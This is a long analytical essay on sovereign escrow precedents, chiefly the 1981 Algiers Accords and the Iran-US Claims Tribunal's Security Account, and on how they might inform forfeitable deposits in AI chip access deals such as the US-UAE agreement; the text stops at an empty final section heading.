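# Sovereign escrow accounts as precedents for forfeitable deposits in AI access deals

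## Escrow between states and the problem of delayed AI access

In escrow, a third party holds money or property and hands it over only when an agreed event occurs. Governments have used it mostly when they distrusted each other too much to trade directly. The United States and Iran ended the Tehran hostage crisis in 1981 with the help of an escrow account, and Libya later paid into another for the families of the Lockerbie bombing's victims. A newer kind of promise between states may need something similar. A few countries, the United States above all, control the best AI chips and models, and they have begun to promise other countries access. If that access comes late, the waiting country can do little about it. One remedy would be an access deposit. The state promising access (the supplier state) would place money with a third party in advance and lose some or all of it if the other state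 (the recipient state) got its access late.

Escrow is most familiar from house purchases. In the United States, a buyer who has agreed on a price usually pays a small part of it, the earnest money, to an escrow agent such as a title company. The agent holds the money under written instructions from both parties, so the seller cannot spend it yet and the buyer cannot simply take it back. When the seller has shown good title and the rest of the price has arrived, the agent gives the money to the seller and the deed to the buyer. The release condition is the event that allows the agent to pay, and the certifier is the person whose confirmation of that event makes the agent do so. If the buyer withdraws for a reason the contract doesn't allow, the seller can keep the earnest money, which is called forfeiture. If they disagree about whether the contract allowed the buyer's reason, the agent holds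 the money until they settle or a court decides.

States usually have no such court to rely on. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts generally protect a foreign state's property from seizure, with exceptions mainly for commercial assets. The escrow agent is also a weak point, because the government where the bank is located can order it to block the account whatever the escrow instructions say. Escrow still helps because the money leaves the depositor's hands before any dispute begins. Nobody has to collect it from an unwilling government, and the parties can fight only over the instruction to pay.

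Held money can serve three purposes. It can secure a debt, as when a landlord takes what a tenant owes from the deposit and returns the rest. It can serve as a reward, as when a homeowner leaves the price of a new roof with an agent who pays the roofer once an inspector approves the work. Or it can be a bond, like bail, which is returned if the defendant appears in court and forfeited otherwise. The court can keep the bail without anyone having to prove that the absence caused a financial loss.

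An access deposit is a bond that the supplier state posts with its own money and gets back if it delivers on time. In theory, a $1 billion bond and a $1 billion reward give the same incentive, because either way the supplier is $1 billion better off if it performs. But the supplier has to fund the bond itself, while another party funds the reward. This difference matters when reading the precedents, because most of the well-known accounts between states secured debts or paid for performance, and a government's willingness to collect a reward does not show that it would post a bond.

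### Bonds and hostages

The idea that a party can gain by exposing itself to loss is old. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the law grants companies a "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing, because it could break its promises without penalty. States are in roughly that position. Schelling also discussed the ancient practice of exchanging hostages. A ruler who sent a child to live at a rival's court put the child at risk if he betrayed the rival, which made his promises more credible. A deposit works the same way, but puts money at risk instead of a person.

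Oliver Williamson, an economist of contracts, formalized the idea in *Credible Commitments* (1983). In his model, a producer builds capacity that is useful to only one buyer, who may cancel after the money is spent. Capacity costs *k* per unit, production costs a further *v*, and the price is *k* + *v*. Once the capacity exists, *k* cannot be recovered, so production makes sense whenever the good is worth more than *v* to the buyer. But a buyer who can cancel for free will do so whenever the good is worth less than the full price. Suppose *k* = 30 and *v* = 50. If the good turns out to be worth 60, the buyer refuses to pay 80, even though producing it would have left the two parties 10 better off in total.

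Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage *h*, equal to *k*, which the producer keeps if the buyer cancels. The buyer would lose 30 by cancelling but only 20 by paying 80 for a good worth 60, so it completes the purchase. In general, the buyer cancels only when the good is worth less than (*k* + *v*) − *h* = *v*, which is exactly when cancelling is sensible. The buyer can still break the deal, but it then bears the producer's loss.

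In an AI access deal the roles are reversed. The recipient state spends money on buildings, power supply and cooling that are worth far less without chips, and the supplier state can hold the chips back. By Williamson's logic, the supplier should post the hostage, in an amount based on the harm from delay. It is unclear whether any government would post that much.

Williamson also warned that a holder who would like to own the hostage has a motive to contrive a breach. He advised a king with two equally cherished daughters to send the ugly one. Cash appeals to any holder, so a recipient state that stood to collect the deposit might find reasons to refuse a shipment or drag out an inspection. This is a good argument for letting neither party hold the money or declare it forfeit.

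### Why a supplier might deliver late

An AI access deal is an agreement in which one state promises another chips, computing power or the use of advanced models by a set date. The supplier government often doesn't own what it promises. Private companies design and sell the chips, and the government controls the export licences. Delivery therefore can't begin until a licence is granted, and an official can withhold one simply by not acting on the application.

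A supplier state has several reasons to delay delivery after signing a deal. It can use the chips in domestic data centres. Delay may also preserve its lead, because chip generations follow each other quickly and hardware that arrives a year late is no longer the best. The supplier also keeps bargaining power. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can currently supply high-end chips at scale, so it could make continued access conditional on further commitments from the Gulf states. A supplier that has already signed a deal can use the same leverage if it hasn't yet delivered.

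Some delays are legitimate, since chips can be diverted to a rival and checking a customer's safeguards takes time. But the recipient cannot tell a genuine security review from one used as an excuse to delay, and a deposit would have to work despite this.

### The US-UAE chip agreement

The best-documented example began on 15 May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build a ten-square-mile campus of data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, including a first phase of 1 gigawatt. American cloud companies and other approved providers would use the computing power. In exchange, the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according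 to the White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) described that pledge as accelerated.

According to unnamed sources cited in Malay Mail (2025), a preliminary agreement between the United States and the UAE covered 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, including 100,000 a year for G42, starting in 2025 and perhaps running to 2030. The official summary, the UAE Embassy's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), includes no chip numbers, delivery dates, penalty for lateness or deposit. In it, the United States undertakes to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", and the two governments agree to set up a working group within 30 days.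 Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that the administration had yet to settle crucial details, rather than merely keeping them private.

By early October 2025 the deal had stalled. investingLive (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that the Emirati investments had not materialized and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted them finalized before he approved the exports. It also cited national-security worries. Tom's Hardware, covering the same report, asked who was causing the delays. The answer depends on what one thinks the two sides had agreed. The Emiratis were late if they had to invest first, but if the investments and exports were supposed to proceed together, Lutnick was using the licences to get the investments early.

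Licences followed within days. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported approvals worth several billion dollars for American customers, such as Oracle, with projects in the Emirates. Arabian Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that the approvals came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in America. In November Microsoft disclosed that it had received licences in September for more than 60,000 chips, under "stringent" safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

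G42 itself had to wait for approval until 19 November, six months after the announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of G42's annual allotment in the reported draft. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that officials were still discussing with the company. The Emirati ambassador confirmed the arrival of a first batch of advanced chips in May 2026, a year after the presidents' ceremony, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

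The obstacle largely disappeared on 10 July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued a rule that lets the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The Bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's standing as a major defence partner, its support for American operations, including Operation Epic Fury, and its reaffirmed promise of matching investment. These reasons had little to do with any delivery schedule. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, called the relaxation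 significant and found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

The rule's full text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), contains something like a forfeiture by the recipient. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise, and if the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The Emirati firms could therefore lose access by missing a deadline, but the United States has put up nothing that it would forfeit for missing one.

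By the autumn of 2026, licences were no longer the main source of doubt about the timetable. Iran had fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in March, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April its armed forces named the Abu Dhabi project as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the schedule. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Expectations for the first stage seem to have varied. The Embassy's page gives 500 megawatts coming online in 2026, while EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gave 200 megawatts in late October.

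If the United States had posted a deposit in May 2025, it is hard to say when, or whether, anyone could have declared it forfeit. The published terms set no deadline. The American government could have blamed delays on the unfinished investments, and later on the war. Chips for Microsoft or Oracle in Abu Dhabi might or might not have counted as access for the UAE. And the department that granted the licences would have had the best evidence of why they were late. A deposit can punish the breach of a definite promise, but the published terms didn't contain one.

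### Five questions for each case

Older arrangements between states met versions of all these difficulties, and some of them coped. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Whose money was it? A government that stakes its own free cash feels the loss. One that stakes money it already could not reach may feel very little.
2. Who held it? The holder needs to be out of both parties' reach, and so does the place where the holder keeps the account.
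3. Who certified the event? A bank can check that a document has arrived. It cannot judge whether a security review was sincere, so a good deal depends on who signs the document and what it has to state.
4. What did delay cost, and to whom? In the Emirati case the waiting fell mainly on the UAE and on Nvidia, while the official who held the licences got firmer investment plans out of it.
5. Who could undo the arrangement? American export rules can change overnight. The July 2026 rule took effect on the day that the Bureau announced it, with no period for public comment, and the law that made this possible would allow a reversal to come just as fast.

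## The Algiers Accords: money held for hostages and for claims

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets in American banks and their foreign branches. In January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans, and the United States controlled about $10 billion of Iranian deposits, securities and gold. American companies and individuals had brought nearly 400 lawsuits against Iran. Some had obtained attachments, court orders that freeze a defendant's property so that the plaintiff can collect from it after winning.

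Neither government could safely go first, because Iran might wait indefinitely for its money after releasing the hostages, and the United States would have little left to offer for them after releasing the money. Iran also refused to negotiate directly with American officials, so Algeria carried proposals between them. The two governments accepted the Algiers Accords on 19 January 1981. Because Algeria was the intermediary, the main text, the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), is a third country's statement of what Iran and the United States promised each other.

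### Money for hostages

Under the Accords, the United States would send the money to a central bank that both sides accepted, and the two sides chose the Bank of England. The account there was in the name of Algeria's central bank, which was the escrow agent. The Bank of England was the depositary, which keeps the account and carries out the escrow agent's orders.

The transfers took place on 20 January, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986). The United States moved Iranian assets to London from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and from the foreign branches of American banks. The assets were 1.63 million ounces of gold, which the parties valued at $940 million, plus securities and cash. The Accords put the total at $7.955 billion. Once the Bank of England confirmed that it held the full amount, Algeria's central bank was to notify the three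 governments, and Iran then had to release the hostages immediately. When the Algerian government certified to its central bank that the 52 hostages had left Iran safely, the central bank would order the Bank of England to pay out the money.

Until Algeria certified the hostages' departure, either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice but the hostages left within the 72 hours, Iran still got its money, so Washington couldn't wait for the plane to take off and then cancel. If the 72 hours ran out with the hostages still in Iran, or if Iran cancelled, everything went back to the United States.

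Algeria's government certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran, and its central bank gave the payment order. Giving one country both jobs would have been a weakness if the departure had been hard to verify, but the United States and Iran could both see whether the hostages had left and would have recognized a false certificate.

The United States staked very little, because the money was Iran's and would have returned to American control if the deal had collapsed. No outcome involved a forfeiture. The escrow solved a problem of timing by letting each side see the other's half of the bargain in place before giving up its own. An account of this kind would not penalize a supplier state that gains from every month of delay in an AI access deal.

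### Who got the money

Iran received a little over a third of the $7.955 billion for its own use. It had agreed to pay its debts to foreign banks first, and the Accords set aside two sums for this. The larger went to syndicated loans, which groups of banks make jointly, and the smaller to debts still in dispute. The table also includes the Security Account, which the parties funded later with other money.

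| Destination | Sum | Purpose | Who ordered payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Account No. 1, New York | $3.667 billion | Syndicated loans with at least one American lender | The New York Fed, on US Treasury instructions |
| Dollar Account No. 2, London | $1.418 billion | Other bank debts and disputed sums | Algeria's central bank, after an agreement or an arbitrators' ruling |
| Iran's central bank | About $2.870 billion | Iran's free use | Algeria's central bank, at once |
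| Security Account, the Netherlands | $1 billion | Awards to American claimants | Algeria's central bank, after an award |

To draw on the London account, an American bank had to agree with Iran's central bank on what Iran owed, and the two had to certify the figure to Algeria. If they couldn't agree within 30 days, either could go to arbitration, and the head of the arbitration panel would certify the figure instead. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is part of the US central bank and acted for the US Treasury, alone directed the money in the New York account.

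This mattered when the New York account turned out to hold too much money. Iran had paid the non-American lenders directly before the Accords, so the banks that managed the loans sent money back. With interest, the balance had reached $485 million by March 1986. The Accords had a rule for surplus money in London but not in New York. The negotiators had drafted one that would have moved the New York surplus to London, but Iran rejected the document that contained it, apparently for unrelated reasons. The US Treasury at first told the Fed to follow the draft rule anyway, but ten days later told it to keep the money.

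Iran asked the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, the arbitration court created by the Accords, to order the money's return. The American lawyers acknowledged that Iran had an interest in the funds but argued that only a new agreement could settle where they should go. In August 1986 the Tribunal found that the United States had to return any money not needed for the loans, and told the parties to negotiate the amount. When they failed to agree, it ordered the transfer of most of the balance in May 1987. By then the United States had kept Iran waiting for more than six years because the agreement didn't say where the leftover money should go. The same gap would have been less useful to either side in London, where Algeria's central bank gave the instructions.

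### The Security Account

About $2 billion more of Iranian money was in American banks inside the United States, and much of it was subject to attachments. To free it, the American government promised to end the lawsuits and move the claims to the new Tribunal in The Hague. Each government appoints three of the Tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. American claimants lost their attachments on Iranian property, and in exchange they got a fund that would pay them if they won.

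The Accords gave the governments 30 days to set up this fund, the Security Account, but setting it up took almost seven months. The United States transferred $2.038 billion to the Netherlands on 17 August 1981, about four weeks late. The Accords set no automatic penalty for either delay. Half of each sum received was to go into the account until it held $1 billion, and the rest was to go to Iran, which received $1.038 billion.

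Iran also had to "promptly make new deposits" whenever the balance fell below $500 million, to restore that minimum. This duty would last until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it, and Iran would then receive whatever was left. The United States did not have to post any security for awards that Iran might win.

The governments asked De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, to manage the depositary. It did so through a separate company, the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, and Algeria's central bank was again the escrow agent. The Dutch and American governments set the rules in an exchange of diplomatic notes on 10 July 1981, printed in the Tractatenblad as *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981). The depositary could not invest the funds in the United States or Iran, which kept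 them away from the two governments most likely to seize them. Creditors also could not attach the money in either signatory state, a more specific protection than the general immunity of central bank assets. The Dutch notes with Iran, which the Tractatenblad printed a few weeks later, contain the same immunity but not the investment ban, and leave investment to the Technical Agreements.

There were two banking contracts dated 17 August 1981, one with De Nederlandsche Bank and one with the Settlement Bank. The second bound the central banks of Algeria and Iran, the New York Fed and the Settlement Bank. It split the Security Account into Account A, which received the incoming money, Account B, which held the fund, and Account C, which collected the interest. If Account B fell below $500 million, the Settlement Bank had to notify the others, and Iran's central bank had to make up the difference.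 The parties waived their immunity from lawsuits over the contract, which they could bring in Amsterdam or, in most cases, before the Tribunal. The replenishment terms contained no provision for what would happen if Iran received the notice and did nothing.

### The dispute over interest

Iran and the United States first disagreed over who should receive the interest, which the Accords did not specify. At 10 percent a year, a rate not unusual for dollars in the early 1980s, a full account would earn $100 million annually. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Case A/1* (1982) records the arguments. Iran wanted the interest as it accrued, arguing that the fund was Iranian property and that it had never agreed to leave more than $1 billion there. The United States replied that the $1 billion limit applied only to the initial funding. It argued that Iran owned only what was left after the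 claimants had been paid, so the interest should stay in the account as extra security.

The Tribunal could find no answer in the text, ordinary banking practice or any shared intention of the parties. It also noted that the escrow agent could act only on written instructions and had none about interest. So it left the interest in the separate interest-bearing account where the banks had already been putting it. Iran could not withdraw the money, but it could use it to replenish the Security Account without asking the United States. Anything left at the end would go to Iran.

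The Tribunal split the bank's fees of $150,000 a month equally. Iran had argued that the account brought it no benefit, but the Tribunal disagreed because the money was paying Iran's debts.

The compromise on interest probably made replenishment much easier at first. Iran could replenish the account with interest that it wasn't allowed to spend on anything else, rather than with oil revenue that it needed during its war with Iraq. The Tribunal later noted that Iran had replenished the account for many years, but didn't say how much of that money came from interest, so those years are weaker evidence that a government will keep sending new money to an account abroad.

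### From award to payment

Once the Tribunal ruled against Iran, the payment did not need Iran's approval. The Tribunal's president notified Algeria's central bank, which instructed the Settlement Bank to send the money to the New York Fed, and the Fed paid the claimant. If a claimant settled with Iran, the Tribunal could record the settlement as an award, and the claimant could be paid the same way.

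This division of labour let the system handle much harder questions than whether the 52 hostages had left Iran. The arbitrators might spend years deciding whether Iran had expropriated a factory and what it had been worth, while the bankers only had to check that an award existed. Iran could contest every point before the tribunal, and it had appointed a third of the arbitrators, but it had no further chance to resist payment once an award was made.

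Americans filed about 4,700 private claims, and the Tribunal and the parties resolved all of them within 20 years, according to a State Department statement that The Jewish Press reproduced. The US government presented claims below $250,000 on the claimants' behalf. The payments came to more than $2.5 billion. The account started with $1 billion, so interest and new deposits must have supplied much of the rest. In 2003 Iran's representative told the Tribunal that no private American claim remained unpaid, and the Tribunal's decision records no American challenge to this.

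No such fund has backed awards against the United States. In March 2020, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. 604-A15 (II:A)/A26 (IV)/B43-FT* (2020) gave Iran a partial victory over property it had bought in the United States before the revolution. The United States had to pay about $29 million and hand over several items, including a Stradivarius violin, according to Smyth (2026), in *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*. Smyth found it unclear whether the United States had complied. In October 2023, Iran's state news agency reported that the United States had paid $43 million under this award into an Iranian account at a Dutch bank, as relayed in China Daily's *US deposits $43m compensation in Iran's account at Dutch bank* (2023). If that is right, the money took about three and a half years to arrive. This is only one award, and sanctions complicate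 any payment to Iran, but American claimants with awards did not have to wait for a government to decide to pay.

### Iran stops replenishing

Large awards often pushed the balance below $500 million, and for about a decade Iran brought it back up. On 5 November 1992, after another round of large payments, the balance fell to $253,628,936.74. The Settlement Bank telexed the parties the same day, as the Technical Agreement required, but Iran did not pay. In January 1993 the American representative at the Tribunal wrote to his Iranian counterpart urging "immediate steps", and that September the United States and the New York Fed filed the claim that became Case A28. This chronology comes from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), issued more than seven years after the claim.

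Only a small amount went into the account in the meantime. In February 1996 the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle several disputes with Iran, including one over the Iranian airliner that an American warship had shot down in 1988. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* shows that Iran authorized the United States to send $15 million of it to the Security Account, including what remained in Dollar Account No. 2, which the two sides then closed. The Security Account was still far short of its minimum. Another $55 million of the settlement went to a New York account of Iran's central bank.

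### The arguments in Case A28

The American case rested mostly on the text. Iran had promised to keep at least $500 million in the account until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied all awards. The president had not done so, and the balance was below $500 million. The United States argued that the value of the remaining claims was irrelevant, because the parties had chosen a fixed minimum so that nobody would have to guess the outcome of undecided cases.

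Iran answered that the account existed for the "sole purpose" of securing and paying claims, and that it was serving that purpose, since every award so far had been paid. According to *Obligation to Replenish Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal Security Account* (2001), by the hearing in November 1999 Iran counted only two private American claims, which it put at no more than $62 million in total before interest. It argued that these could not realistically exhaust the account and that it should not have to set aside $500 million to cover them. The United States pointed to its own counterclaim in Case B1, which had a face value of more than $500 million. Iran replied that a counterclaim was not a "claim" for this purpose and that this one could at most reduce what the United States owed Iran.

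The parties also disagreed about how the duty had arisen. Behzad Nabavi, who had led Iran's negotiators in 1981, testified that Iran had offered the account freely, to show that the new government honoured its obligations. Iran's lawyers therefore argued that the promise should be read narrowly, especially since the United States had given no matching guarantee. William Lake, one of the American drafters, testified that the United States had asked for security. American lawyers added that the United States had given up the attachments in exchange for that security. They also produced a December 1980 message in which Iran offered a guarantee that would "never drop below $500 million". In the dispute over interest, they said, Iran had repeatedly argued that the interest need not go into the account because Iran would replenish the account anyway.

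Iran also argued that, even if the text went against it, changed circumstances entitled it to "approximate performance", meaning that it could carry out the treaty's purpose without following its exact terms. It said it was less able to pay because oil prices had fallen, the war with Iraq had dragged on, and the United States had helped Iraq, attacked Iranian oil platforms and kept up trade sanctions. The United States denied the accusations and said that Iran could have foreseen the circumstances in 1981, since the war had already begun.

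At the hearing, Iran offered through its representative to add the money needed immediately if the account was ever too small to pay an award.

### What the Tribunal found, and what it would not order

The United States won nearly every point about what the duty meant. The Tribunal found the text "clear and unambiguous". Iran had to provide security as well as payment, and the $500 million minimum was that security. The Tribunal could look up the balance, but it could not know the most Iran might still owe without first deciding all the remaining cases. It also rejected the idea that a counterclaim could never lead to an award against Iran. If the parties had wanted the minimum to shrink as the claims did, they could have written that in 1981. Iran's arguments about changed circumstances and approximate performance also failed, since it admitted it could pay.

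The Tribunal concluded that Iran had been in breach since November 1992 but declined to order it to remedy the breach. Although Iran had not paid for eight years, the Tribunal said it expected both governments to keep their promises and could not assume that Iran would continue to break this one. It also wrote that it appreciated Iran's pledge and understood why Iran thought further deposits unnecessary.

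The United States had also suggested a remedy that didn't depend on Iran's cooperation. Whenever the Security Account's balance was too low, the United States would pay any award it owed Iran into the account instead of to Iran directly. The money would still have belonged to Iran, so the United States would have gained only a fuller account. Iran objected that this amounted to enforcement, which the Accords left to national courts. The Tribunal denied the request on the same ground as before, that it could not anticipate continued non-compliance, so it never decided whether it had the power to order the remedy.

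In a separate opinion, one of the Iranian arbitrators called the $500 million level "presently unnecessary and irrational". He agreed with the tribunal's refusal to order Iran to replenish the account but strongly disagreed that Iran had broken its promise.

### A second attempt

Iran still did not pay. In August 2001 the United States again asked for an order, and the Tribunal refused within three weeks. The United States then opened a new case, A33. It asked for an order requiring Iran to replenish the account, at least $100,000 for the costs of the first case and, most importantly, a suspension of Iran's claims against the United States until Iran complied. The suspension would have given the United States leverage, because Iran was seeking far more at the Tribunal than the roughly $250 million missing from the account.

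Iran argued that the Tribunal had already rejected this request and could not reconsider it. On the merits, it conceded that it had not complied with the letter of the Accords but maintained that it had fulfilled their purpose. It repeated its pledge to cover any shortfall and said the pledge would hold until the Tribunal had dealt with the American counterclaim.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) went a little further than the first decision. The Tribunal admitted that its expectation "did not materialize" and treated Iran's continued default since 2000 as a new matter it could rule on. It formally requested that Iran comply, noting that it usually phrased its orders as requests. But it added that it had done all it could, because the Accords gave it no power to enforce its decisions. It refused to suspend Iran's claims, because its job was to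 decide them, and it awarded no costs.

Twelve years after the telex, the United States had two rulings that Iran was in breach and one request that Iran stop, but Iran had paid no new money.

### Topping up without leverage

Iran did not have to send the initial $1 billion, because the money was already in American banks, and the United States released the rest of it only when the account was ready. But once the interest no longer covered the gap, Iran had to replenish the account by moving in money from outside, giving up control of that money and getting nothing new in return. The United States had given up the frozen assets and the lawsuits in 1981, and it could not reclaim them when Iran stopped paying eleven years later.

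Lost leverage was only part of the reason for the failure. The minimum had also outlived much of its purpose. The claims shrank as the Tribunal worked through them, but the $500 million stayed fixed, so each year Iran had to lock up more money for every dollar it might still owe. Iran's forecast also proved right, at least for private claimants. The money left in the account after 1992, with interest and the $15 million from the settlement, was enough to pay them. If the account had run out with awards still unpaid, claimants could have gone to national courts around the world, and Iran might well have paid.

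The American answer is also fair. In 1992 nobody knew that the remaining money would be enough. A claimant with a pending case had lost half of the promised security and received in its place a pledge from the Iranian government, which the account was meant to make unnecessary.

An access deposit could run into the same trouble if it depended on replenishment. If a supplier state missed a delivery date and forfeited a tranche, meaning one part of its deposit, it would have to restore the balance just after being penalized, probably while disputing the penalty. The recipient state would again rely on the supplier's goodwill. Posting the full amount at the start would avoid this, though it would cost the supplier more to set up.

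Case A28 also suggests two ways to keep a depositor replenishing an account. The first is a minimum balance that falls as the remaining obligations fall. The Tribunal observed that the parties could have adopted one, and it would have weakened Iran's best argument for no longer replenishing the account. The second, proposed by the United States, is to divert money owed to the depositor into the account. This worked in 1996, on a small scale and with Iran's consent. If the two governments had written it into the Accords, the United States would not have needed Iran's consent or the Tribunal's permission later. But it works only if the other side regularly owes the depositor money.

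### The account today

The legal framework still exists. In May 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, showed no termination date for the Netherlands' agreement with the United States (*Exchange of Notes between the Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, 1981) or for its agreement with Iran, which has a separate entry. US regulations checked in February 2026 still contained the Treasury's *Direction for establishing an escrow agreement*, under which the New York Fed is "licensed, authorized, directed and compelled" to take part in the escrow arrangements with the Bank of England or the Settlement Bank.

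The Tribunal was also still working in early 2026, mainly on Iranian claims against the United States. Smyth reported that these were believed to be worth tens of billions of dollars. Most concern military equipment that the Shah's government bought before the revolution. The two governments have settled that dispute only in part (Treasury Office of Inspector General, 2021). The Security Account was never meant to pay such claims, since it covers only awards against Iran.

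Neither government appears to publish the account's current balance. In September 2004 it was still below $500 million. There is no sign that Iran has since restored the minimum, or that the Tribunal's president has issued the certificate that would close the account and send the remaining money to Iran.

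## Iran's prepayments for American arms and French enriched uranium

The Algiers escrow covered bank deposits, securities and gold, but not the money the Shah's government had paid in advance for American weapons, which stayed in a Pentagon account. France also held about $1 billion that Iran had lent for a uranium enrichment plant. In both cases Iran paid early for strategic technology and cancelled much of its order around the time of the 1979 revolution, and the supplier later refused to deliver what Iran still wanted.

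The Pentagon held Iran's arms payments in what it called a trust fund and decided when to spend them, and in France the borrower spent Iran's loan on the enrichment plant. Neither arrangement was an escrow, because no third party held the money and could return it when deliveries stopped. Iran had to recover it from the governments it was in dispute with, which took about 12 years in France and 36 in the United States.

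### The arms trust fund

Under the Foreign Military Sales program, a foreign government buys weapons from the US government, which orders them from manufacturers. Iran joined in 1964, and by 1979 its program was worth $20 billion, according to McAsey's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). The Pentagon billed Iran every quarter and required payment 90 days before its own payments to the manufacturers were due. American law also required buyers to promise to cover any cancellation costs.

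These payments protected the seller. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported in *Better Accounting Needed for Foreign Countries' Deposits for Arms Purchases* that they were collected to protect against loss, and put the total from all buyers at about $8.5 billion in September 1980. In Williamson's terms, the payments were a hostage posted by the buyer, and they gave no protection to a buyer whose weapons never arrived.

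On 3 February 1979, days before the revolution triumphed, an Iranian deputy war minister and a Pentagon official signed the *Memorandum of Understanding concerning the revisions of Foreign Military Sales (FMS) letters* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980). It cancelled Iran's orders for 160 F-16 fighters, seven radar planes and 16 reconnaissance jets, and reduced many others. The United States was to look for other buyers and credit Iran with the proceeds. It also promised to move Iran's unspent money into an interest-bearing account.

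Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept paying manufacturers out of the fund. The balance fell from about $640 million on the day of the memorandum to about $112 million at the end of June, according to GAO (1979). The auditors thought the memorandum's wording was too vague to make Iran clearly liable for this continued work. They also found that even $640 million would not have covered the cost of ending the major contracts immediately, which the Pentagon roughly estimated at $817 million or more. They proposed collecting more from buyers in advance.

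### Who stopped the deliveries

According to the American account in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* (1988), Iran stopped its quarterly payments in late 1978 and the United States suspended deliveries in response. But the Pentagon's own ledger shows Iranian deposits of $120 million in December 1978 and $228 million in January 1979, though these may have been less than Iran owed. In February, Iran deposited $128.

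In July the United States made the fund solvent again by buying some destroyers that Iran no longer wanted, and offered to resume shipments of less sensitive equipment. Apparently none had left by 4 November, when the students seized the embassy. Carter's freeze then blocked everything. In March 1981, after the hostages were home, the Reagan administration told Iran through Algeria that it would not allow the export of Iran's military equipment but would reimburse its cost "in so far as possible".

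Iran told the Tribunal that the United States had been withholding Iranian property since 1978, so neither the hostage crisis nor the war with Iraq could explain the refusal to return it. Iran had sent equipment to America for repair under contracts that, it said, required return within 84 days at most. The United States answered that Iran had also failed to protect classified information and had used American weapons for more than self-defence.

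### Case B1

These disputes became Case B1 at the Claims Tribunal. Iran made six claims, including one for $1.43 billion over items that it said the Pentagon had billed for but never delivered, and reportedly another for $5 billion over non-delivery. In 1988, the Tribunal dismissed a claim over 332 allegedly defective helicopters.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's ruling on Claim 4 that August matters most for an access deposit. Iran wanted the return of equipment it owned, including an F-14 fighter, two helicopters, an air-defence system and a large quantity of goods it had sent for repair. In the Algiers Accords, the United States had promised to transfer Iran's property "subject to the provisions of U.S. law applicable prior to November 14, 1979". That law let the president block arms exports for reasons of world peace, security or foreign policy. The tribunal held that it could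 not review the president's judgment, so the refusal to return the equipment was lawful and Iran could get no damages for it. But the United States had to pay the equipment's full value as of 26 March 1981, when it had announced its refusal.

An access deposit could fail for the same reason. If a supplier state promises chips subject to its export laws, refusing a licence may not be a breach, and the state would get its deposit back if it forfeits it only for a breach. To prevent this, the agreement would have to make the state forfeit the deposit when the chips were late, even if it had lawfully refused the licence. A government that values its discretion over exports would probably resist such a clause.

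In 1991 the United States paid Iran $278 million to settle a claim for military equipment to which Iran held title.

### The $1.7 billion settlement

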